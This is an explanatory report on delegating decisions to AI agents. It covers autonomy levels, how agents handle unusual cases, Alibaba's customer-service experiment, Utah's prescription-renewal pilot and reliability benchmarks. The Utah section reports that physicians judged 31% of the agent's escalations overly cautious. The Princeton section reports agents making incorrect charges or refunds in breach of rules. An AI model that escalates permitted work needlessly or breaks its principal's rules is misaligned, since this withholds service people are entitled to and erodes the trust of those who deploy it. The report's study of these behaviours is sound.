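# How far AI agents can take over decisions, and how they perform on unusual cases

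## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses software tools to take actions, such as issuing a payment, changing a customer's record or sending an email, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An AI model within the system, usually a large language model, chooses what to do next. Delegating a decision to an agent means letting it make the decision and carry it out without a person's approval each time. The person or organisation the agent decides for is called the principal, a term from economics and law.

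Organisations already use agents to write code and serve customers, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". A principal who delegates can therefore get many more decisions made than before, but whether they are the decisions the principal would have wanted depends largely on how the agent handles unusual cases.

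Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent reads each request, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and pays or refuses. The shop, not the customer, is the principal, even though the customer is the one talking to the agent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects third parties, lists what must be clear in such an arrangement: whom the assistant is acting for, whether an instruction or approval really holds for that person or organisation, and whether the action stays within the assistant's permission. All three are in doubt when a customer writes "your manager has already agreed to this".

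### What the principal hands over

Delegation involves more than dividing a job into tasks and assigning them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes it as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The framework also includes clear roles and limits, clarity of intent, and some means for the parties to establish trust. At the refund desk, authority is the permission to pay or refuse. Responsibility is the duty to handle each request properly, including checking the order before paying. Accountability means having to answer for the result when a customer complains or the books do not balance.

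The shop can easily give the agent authority by connecting it to the payment system and setting a limit. Accountability is much harder to transfer to software. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts between agents that would make each agent in a chain accountable for everything it accepted, including work it passed on, and might require it to post a financial stake beforehand. IMDA's position is that humans must remain accountable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, has separate formal definitions for accountability and authority. "Ownership" links an agent to the person accountable for it, and "delegation" gives the agent a limited right to act for a limited time. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's right to trade expires at the end of that period, but Alice remains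 its owner.

Likewise, the shop is still responsible for refunds that none of its staff saw. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", an existing term for an arrangement in which people without meaningful control over an outcome are included mainly to absorb the blame. A principal can keep the right to decide (formal authority) while losing much of its actual control over the outcome (real authority).

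*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes delegated agency as a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act. It counts a poor choice inside the bounds as a loss, and any action outside them as a violation of authority. If the shop's agent may pay up to $200, refusing a valid $40 claim is a poor choice, while paying out $900 is a violation even if the customer deserved the money. The accuracy figures below concern choices inside the bounds.

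How wide the bounds should be depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven relevant characteristics, including how much a failure would matter, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund today, the shop can pay it next week, but money paid to a fraudster is usually gone. Checking that an order was 31 days old takes a second, but checking a customer's story about a damaged parcel may take longer than deciding the claim. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work with low stakes and reversible effects. In high-stakes fields, they would grant access for one task at a time, with a person's approval where appropriate. It therefore makes sense to delegate by decision class, a group of decisions of one type under the same rules. Refund requests are one class at the shop, and closing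 customer accounts would be another.

### Advising, deciding with approval, deciding alone

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It can do little, but it has high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback can do more but has less autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers do not have to grant an agent more of it because the agent is more capable.

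Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, through the levels of driving automation, to the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose for agents. IMDA's January text uses four levels; the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported an update on 20 May that added new practices and case studies. Three modes are enough to describe who decides.

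| Mode | Role of the person, in Feng and colleagues | Level in IMDA | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | The agent recommends; a clerk pays or refuses |
| Deciding with approval | Collaborator, consultant or approver | Agent and human collaborate; agent operates, human approves | The agent prepares the payment; a clerk confirms it |
| Deciding alone | Observer | Agent operates, human observes | The agent pays or refuses; staff may audit afterwards |

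The fit is rough. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which at a refund desk would be the customer, but the roles in the table belong to the shop's staff. The "approver" role also combines two modes. In IMDA's version, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, so in a shop with a $200 threshold the agent decides alone on small refunds and needs consent for large ones. The mode depends on the type of decision, so one agent can work in several modes, but a decision is fully delegated only when the agent makes it alone.

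An agent can apply a threshold of that sort mechanically, because the shop set it in advance and the agent can read the amount. Escalation means handing a case back to a person instead of deciding it. This requires more of the agent, because often the only trigger is the agent noticing that something about the case seems wrong. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent decides itself, so an agent that escalates 100 of the day's 1,000 requests has a coverage of 90%.

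### Three kinds of unusual case

A routine case resembles many earlier ones and falls plainly under the rules. For example, a customer wants to return a jumper that is the wrong size, with the tags still on, nine days after ordering it. Cases can be unusual in ways that make quite different demands on an agent.

Some unusual cases are rare but covered by the policy. For example, the policy may contain a paragraph on recalled products that applies twice a year, and the agent only has to find it and apply it. Machine learning researchers call these atypical cases. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) distinguishes them from out-of-distribution cases because they are valid instances that the ordinary process produces, but rarely.

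Other unusual cases combine familiar features in a new way. Suppose a customer returns one half of a two-for-one offer, paid for partly with store credit, after a late delivery. The shop has rules for promotions, store credit and delays, but no written rule for which prevails. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a similar gap in τ³, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. One policy clause doesn't make clear whether a customer may chain permitted steps into a workaround. The benchmark treats the workaround as correct in one task and incorrect in another, under the same policy. The simulated customer is instructed to ask for the workaround in the first task and to refuse it in the second, but this difference doesn't clarify what the clause allows.

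Rule-writers cannot foresee every case, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, retells his example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart held that a judge has to use discretion in these uncertain cases. More careful drafting helps only up to a point, since some ambiguity remains even after definitions are added, as *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) notes in its discussion of Hart. Past decisions help more, because once someone has ruled on a bicycle, the ruling covers later bicycles. A kind of case that was once unforeseen can then become merely rare, provided that somebody records the ruling and the agent can consult it.

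*PolicyBank* (2026) lists common gaps in business rules, including valid reasons that a policy omits, assumptions it never states and wording that can be read in several ways. When an agent meets a gap, it often should not decide at all. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of support tests made by deleting decisive clauses from two rules. An agent that makes a plausible guess fails the affected tickets; it passes only if it leaves the undetermined fields alone or escalates to a human.

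Vague wording creates another problem, because the rule applies to the case but doesn't settle it. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 return requests that involve ambiguities in Amazon's actual return policy, such as its requirement that items be in "unused" condition. They designed each request to have at least two defensible outcomes among seven possible ones, which include a full refund, a gift card and escalation. Frontier models disagreed with one another on identical requests, and two human annotators who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. An agent's accuracy on such cases is meaningful only if the principal could say, on reflection, which of the defensible outcomes it wanted.

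### Rare, difficult and novel

Whether a case is unusual is a separate question from whether it is hard. Deciding from a photograph whether a pair of shoes counts as unused is difficult, but a busy shoe shop does it every day. The recall paragraph is rarely needed but easy to apply. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), which covers the systems self-driving cars use to perceive objects, notes "a clear distinction between the concept of rare versus hard", but also that models tend to do poorly on both.

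Rarity can still cause failure by itself. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of eight is no more complex than a shift of three, but GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 50% or above on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all the others. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) compared common and rare versions of several tasks using OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The gap had largely disappeared, though it returned on harder examples. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) adds a cleaner experiment, in which training runs differed only in how often one task appeared. Larger models learned the infrequent tasks much better than smaller ones did. How much rarity hurts performance therefore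 depends on the model. It also depends on how rare a case is in the training data, which may differ from how rare it is in the agent's work. For example, a shop may get its first request about a cracked violin even though the internet has plenty of advice on repairing them.

A case is novel when the agent has nothing similar to go on. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as one whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so it stops being a corner case once examples of it are added to the data. In comparing this definition with older classifications, the paper distinguishes "novel" scenarios, which are absent from training but no more likely to end in a collision, from "risky" ones, which are present in training but still dangerous. It also points out that one earlier scheme labels a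 traffic jam an anomaly, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. People's sense of what is exceptional is therefore a poor guide to what is exceptional for the machine. More examples help with rare cases, but a gap in the policy needs a decision from the principal.

### The refund desk in numbers

Suppose that 900 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are routine and the agent decides 98% of them correctly. The other 100 are unusual in some way, and it decides 60% of those correctly. The agent then gets 882 routine and 60 unusual requests right, for an average accuracy of 94.2%. It makes 18 errors on routine requests and 40 on unusual ones, so the unusual requests are a tenth of the cases but account for more than two thirds of the errors.

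Suppose a botched product launch raises unusual requests to 300 a day, while routine ones drop to 700. The agent's accuracy on each kind of request stays the same, but it now handles 686 routine and 180 unusual requests correctly, for an overall accuracy of 86.6%. Its daily errors rise from 58 to 134.

The general rule is that overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and accuracies a₁, a₂ and so on:

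overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) derives how a fixed system's error changes when the shares of different kinds of case change. With two kinds, the change in error equals the change in share multiplied by the gap in error between them. At the refund desk, that is 0.2 × 0.38, or 7.6 percentage points, which matches the drop from 94.2% to 86.6%. With more than two kinds, the change is at most the total share that has moved multiplied by the gap between the kinds with the highest and lowest error. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it handles in use.

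An agent's average score on one mix of cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will score on another. A second agent that scored 94.2% on both routine and unusual requests would have the same monthly figures at the shop, but it would still score 94.2% after the botched launch. Kim and colleagues show how much an average can hide, using a simulation with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. When two large groups made up 90% of the training data, accuracy averaged about 66% across all four groups but was only about 31% for the worst-served group.

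These quantities give a working measure of the principal's effective authority, or what it gets out of delegation. The measure has two parts, the number of decisions the agent makes for the principal and the share that match what the principal would have wanted. With the original mix and full coverage, the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day for the shop, and 94.2% of them are as the shop would want. If the agent instead escalated exactly the 100 unusual requests, it would make 900 decisions, 98% of them right, and leave 100 to the staff. The measure counts every decision equally, so a wrongly paid $5 refund weighs as much as a wrongly paid $2,000 one. A shop whose unusual requests tend to be its most expensive would have to weight errors by their cost.

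## Which routine decisions do agents already handle reliably in practice?

Organisations usually give an agent only the part of a decision class where rules settle most cases and a mistake does limited damage. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a matrix for choosing that part. Its two dimensions are ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much damage a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse). The examples come from One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026.

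| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | An agent turns a marketer's request into a database query that selects a group of customers |
| Consequential | Low | High | Agents act for customers, for instance by upgrading a plan or opening a support ticket |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Agents draft campaign ideas and content, and marketers choose among them |
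| Strategic | High | High | An agent recommends how to manage power use in the network, and people decide |

MIT CISR advises companies to automate routine decisions and let people lead on strategic ones. Agents can also make consequential decisions if the company sets limits in advance and people handle the exceptions. One NZ's practice doesn't fit this advice neatly. Its marketing teams still check the customer groups the agent selects before they launch a campaign, although this is the safest type in the matrix. Its customer-service agents, whose mistakes are more serious, resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. One NZ's leaders ruled that the company could never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that constraint to decide which interactions need a person. The company also tests each new agent on a small group of customers first.

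The briefing is better evidence of where companies delegate decisions to agents than of how well those agents decide. It draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. The agent that selects customer groups cut the time for that task by 60%, but the briefing gives no error rate for the agent. It also does not say what counts as a "resolved" question.

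The matrix also sorts types of decision, but cases within one type can differ a great deal. The same refund desk receives requests that are low in ambiguity, such as a refund for a jumper in the wrong size, and more ambiguous ones, such as a refund for half of a two-for-one offer. An organisation that wants to delegate only the clear cases therefore has to sort them as they arrive.

### Customer service at Alibaba

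Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, divided work this way on Taobao, its main online marketplace, and measured the results in a randomised experiment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer-service chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. Most of the researchers are at universities, and one works at Alibaba. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, so the experiment is useful mainly for showing how such a division of work operates.

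Alibaba labelled a chat as AI-eligible if it concerned a standardised issue that the agent could in principle resolve. Only 5.8% of chats qualified. The agent worked out the customer's problem from the order and the chat history, asked follow-up questions, and applied the same standard procedures that human workers follow. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on eligible chats and handle their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the launch to the 17 days after it.

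Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back about the same problem within seven days. Eligible chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives the time saving as 16.8% because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages. The percentages here are converted from those differences.) Ratings rose by 0.09 points on ineligible chats, which people still handled from start to finish. Workers with an agent switched away from those chats less often, which suggests that they had more attention to give them.

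The finding that customers did not come back more often is less certain for eligible chats. The main estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but grouping the data by hour instead of by day gave a significant rise of 2.5 points.

Supervisors could take over a chat at any time. Two monitoring algorithms also escalated chats. One did so when the customer's request exceeded the agent's abilities (technical escalation), and the other when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (emotional escalation). Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers in the control group had handled alone.

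| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

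Alibaba set aside 94% of its chats as unsuitable for the agent, which still finished only about a third of the rest without help. If the refund desk had the same proportions, 58 of its 1,000 daily requests would go to the agent and it would complete about 20. Of the chats that Alibaba's agent finished alone, 73% were payment questions and only 3% were after-sales questions, although after-sales questions made up nearly half of all chats on the platform.

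In the chats it finished, the agent seems to have solved the problem about as often as a person would have, since customers were no more likely to contact the shop again. They still rated the service much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. Whether the agent counts as reliable therefore depends on whether the shop measures repeat contacts or ratings.

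Technical escalations took extra time but did not measurably reduce quality, while emotional ones went badly on every measure. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and did less to find information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when they think a conversation can no longer be saved.

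These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole because Alibaba randomised workers, not escalations. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the issue and the tone of the customer's first message. But emotional escalations are by definition chats where the customer later became unhappy, and many customers in the matched chats never did. Some of the 0.93-point gap would therefore probably have appeared even if the takeover had gone perfectly.

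### Prescription renewals in Utah

Prescribing carries more risk than the decisions at Alibaba, because a mistake can injure a patient rather than just annoy a customer. Since January 2026, Doctronic has been testing an agent that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. The test runs under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Under it, the state's licensing division does not enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

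The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent then checks Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacy dispensing records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Next it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The agent approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and passes the case to a physician if they don't or if they raise a safety concern.

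Doctronic proposed the list of eligible drugs. Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed it for the state and had several riskier drugs removed before the launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the total at 191 drugs, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in the journal JAMA Health Forum, puts it at 192.

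#### What the results measure

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Overall, at least one physician accepted 97% of the renewal recommendations. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

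For every 1,000 requests, the agent recommended 720 renewals. The first physician accepted about 655 of them and the second about 43 more, which left about 22 that neither accepted. Of the 280 cases the agent escalated, about 87 could have been renewed without escalation.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had accepted, where a fresh reader might have found other problems. If two physicians each queried 9% of renewals at random, 99% would be accepted by at least one of them, but only 83% by both. The 91% figure does not have this bias, but both figures measure agreement, not patients' health. The physicians also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about.

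Fierce Healthcare reports that all the reviewers were Doctronic physicians. The sample was also small, since the agreement ends the first phase after 250 patients. If each patient made one request, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points either way. Even if none of those renewals had hurt anyone, the sample would be too small to rule out a true harm rate as high as 1.7%.

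About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. It also mentioned that an outside team had attacked the system and found possible vulnerabilities. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another, and lists an independent evaluation as under way.

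#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot and complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board argued, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports, that every refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase, and it kept the pilot going.

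This reply is a good defence of the first phase, but it does not address the board's fears about the later ones. While a physician must approve each renewal, the agent is deciding with approval, and the published results cover only that mode. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe.

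Accounts of that next step conflict. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks a 10% sample of cases. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement, physicians in the second phase review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, though only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Sampling begins in the third phase, at 5–10% of renewals a month. The state can amend these terms in writing.

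Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October 2026, Utah announced more clinical pilots, including acne care and postpartum physical therapy, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A few days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the companies it covered.

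Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next phase. Utah does set minimums for Legion, another company with a renewal pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both miss the 98% threshold, although the two pilots may not define agreement in the same way.

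Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates too cautiously. In its data sheet, however, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If the agent approved all the cases it now escalates unnecessarily and nothing else changed, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the agent cannot identify exactly which escalations a physician would later call unnecessary, so a looser threshold would also let through some cases that needed a physician. The company would then have to measure the agreement rate again.

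### Approving but not refusing

Doctronic's agent can approve prescription renewals, but it passes uncertain cases to a physician. It can turn patients away only for administrative reasons, such as when it cannot match the name on the bottle to the person asking, and a human makes any other decision to refuse.

Canada's immigration department applies the same principle to visitor visas, though with simpler technology than an AI agent. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and later extended the system to applications from all other countries. Software sorts the applications by complexity, using rules and statistical models built on officers' past decisions. For the most routine group, the system itself can find that an applicant is eligible. It cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and an officer still checks whether the person is admissible, for instance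 on criminal or security grounds.

A rule like this can make an agent's decisions more accurate without improving the agent. If 800 of the refund desk's 900 routine requests deserve a refund, an agent that is right 98% of the time on both valid and invalid claims refuses 16 valid ones and pays 2 invalid ones. If the shop lets the agent pay claims but sends every intended refusal to a clerk, the agent makes 786 payments, of which 784, or 99.7%, are correct. The clerk receives the other 114 cases and can approve the 16 valid claims among them.

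The gain depends on most requests deserving approval. If only 100 of the 900 claims were valid, the same agent would make 114 payments, 16 of them wrong, so its accuracy on the decisions left to it would drop to 86%. The rule suits renewals of long-standing prescriptions, because most are appropriate, but it would work badly for a grant programme that rejects nine applicants in ten.

The rule also does not address wrong approvals. In Utah, a wrong renewal can harm a patient, while a cautious escalation causes a delay. At the refund desk, a wrong payment is harder to undo than a wrong refusal, so the shop would also need a payment limit. Canada still has officers check admissibility for a similar reason.

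For some decisions, neither outcome is a safe default. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, which excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is believable. Any award favours one side at the other's expense, so the association could not let the system decide in one direction only. Instead, both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award and issues the final one.

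### How much screening contributes

Each of these organisations chose beforehand which cases its agent would handle. This screening may be why the results look acceptable, but the deployments don't prove it. Alibaba never gave its agent the ineligible chats, and Utah's agreement forbids renewals of drugs that are not on the list, so neither shows how the agent would have done without screening. Organisations may also be more willing to publish results for cases they expected to go well.

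The arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose the shop lets its agent handle only single-item claims under $200 with no promotion or store credit, and this screen stops 70 of the 100 unusual requests, along with 50 routine ones that look odd. The agent is left with 850 routine and 30 unusual requests. At the accuracies assumed earlier (98% and 60%), it gets 851 of the 880 right, or 96.7%, compared with 94.2% when it decides everything. Its daily errors fall from 58 to 29, but staff have to decide the other 120 requests.

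A screen of this kind can only use facts that are available before the agent starts work. Utah's list sorts cases by drug, so it can miss risks that depend on the patient. For example, a common blood-pressure tablet can become unsuitable after a new diagnosis of kidney disease, which a pharmacy's record of filled prescriptions would not show. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memorandum that a full medical history is most informative when treating long-term conditions, the pilot's main use. It also notes that prescriptions are often renewed without one elsewhere. Telehealth services renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they lack, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office concedes that this comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency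 doctor can examine them.

The Office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would record the reasons of those who decline. For some drugs it went further, proposing to take flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and to require patients on three anti-clotting drugs to answer questions about bleeding before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These questions screen the patient as well as the drug, but the agent has to ask them and interpret the replies.

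The Alibaba chats had the same limitation. Alibaba classified each chat at the start, when it could not know whether a customer with a standard payment question would later raise something else. More than four in ten of the agent's chats ended in a technical escalation, even though Alibaba had classified all of them as suitable.

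## How reliable are agents over repeated decisions and long tasks?

The refund desk's average accuracy of 94.2% counts each decision once, so it doesn't show whether two customers with identical requests will get the same answer, or how far the agent would get through a job that requires many decisions. These questions matter more as principals delegate longer tasks, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. A reliable agent is consistently right rather than just right on average, copes with small changes in its input, and fails in ways people can predict.

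### Twenty decisions in a row

If an agent decides each case correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting k cases right in a row is pᵏ. An agent that is right 98% of the time therefore has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of getting 20 cases right in a row.

| Accuracy per decision | 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
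| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The shop has little reason to care about unbroken runs for ordinary refunds, because a wrong payment to one customer doesn't affect the other 19 decisions. The formula matters when the decisions depend on one another. If the shop asks the agent to match 20 deliveries to a supplier's invoices each month and pay the total, a single mismatch makes the payment wrong. At 98% accuracy per match, that would happen about one month in three.

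The assumption that errors are independent also needs checking. One agent might err at random on 2% of requests, while another errs only on refunds for foreign-currency orders, which it always gets wrong. If 2% of orders are in foreign currency, both agents are 98% accurate, and both have about a 67% chance of getting 20 randomly chosen requests right. But if the same request comes in 20 times, the first agent still has only about a 67% chance of getting it right every time, whereas the second does so for 98% of requests. The second agent's errors are also easier to manage, because the shop can find the pattern and send those orders to a clerk.

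### What a team at Princeton measured

Most benchmarks run each task once and report the average, so they can't distinguish between these two agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure more than this average. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

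| Dimension | Metrics | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool failures; changes in data formats and tool interfaces; reworded instructions | Accuracy under the changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures); Brier score, which combines both | The agent's confidence in its own work, compared with the result |
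| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the breaches are | An AI model's reading of what the agent did |

The team calculates outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that fails a task all five times also scores 1, because the metric measures only whether the outcomes match, and correctness is measured separately by the accuracy score.

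The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The airline part of τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

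Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions. The newest models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, but every model's most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

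In the latest results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The most reliable agent gets 74.6% of tasks right, which is below the highest accuracy. The highest score for outcome consistency is 0.87. An agent would score about that if, in every five tasks, all five of its runs agreed on four and one run differed on the fifth.

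These two ranges are hard to compare directly because the reliability score starts high, which leaves less room to improve. It starts high partly because even the weakest agent scores 0.92 on robustness. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score closes. Between the least and the most accurate agent on the tracker, the error rate falls by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

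About four fifths of that improvement comes from predictability, while consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. The predictability score is also less separate from accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend, because they use the Brier score, and an agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore just be the gain in accuracy counted again.

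Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the invented agents with random slips and currency problems illustrate. They accept that an agent that never errs is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, so accuracy alone does not show how reliable they are.

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. It included just 26 airline tasks and gave the models one set of tools and instructions per benchmark. The team also had to fix its methods after the first version. A mistake in the formula had given a score of zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, and some agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers. Princeton reports that the general trend still holds after these corrections and the addition of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The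 tracker doesn't yet cover models released since then.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Running the same task repeatedly is a good test of an agent that handles separate requests. It is less informative about work that accumulates, such as a ledger or policy manual that an agent edits week after week, because an error stays in the document and later edits build on it.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of work called DELEGATE-52. It contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. The researchers used edits that can be undone so that they could score long sequences of edits without paying experts to write the correct version of every document.

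One document is the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The researchers first ask the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, where the model sees only those files, they ask it to merge them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers then repeat the process on the result with another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. Each session also includes related but irrelevant documents, because an office assistant would come across those too.

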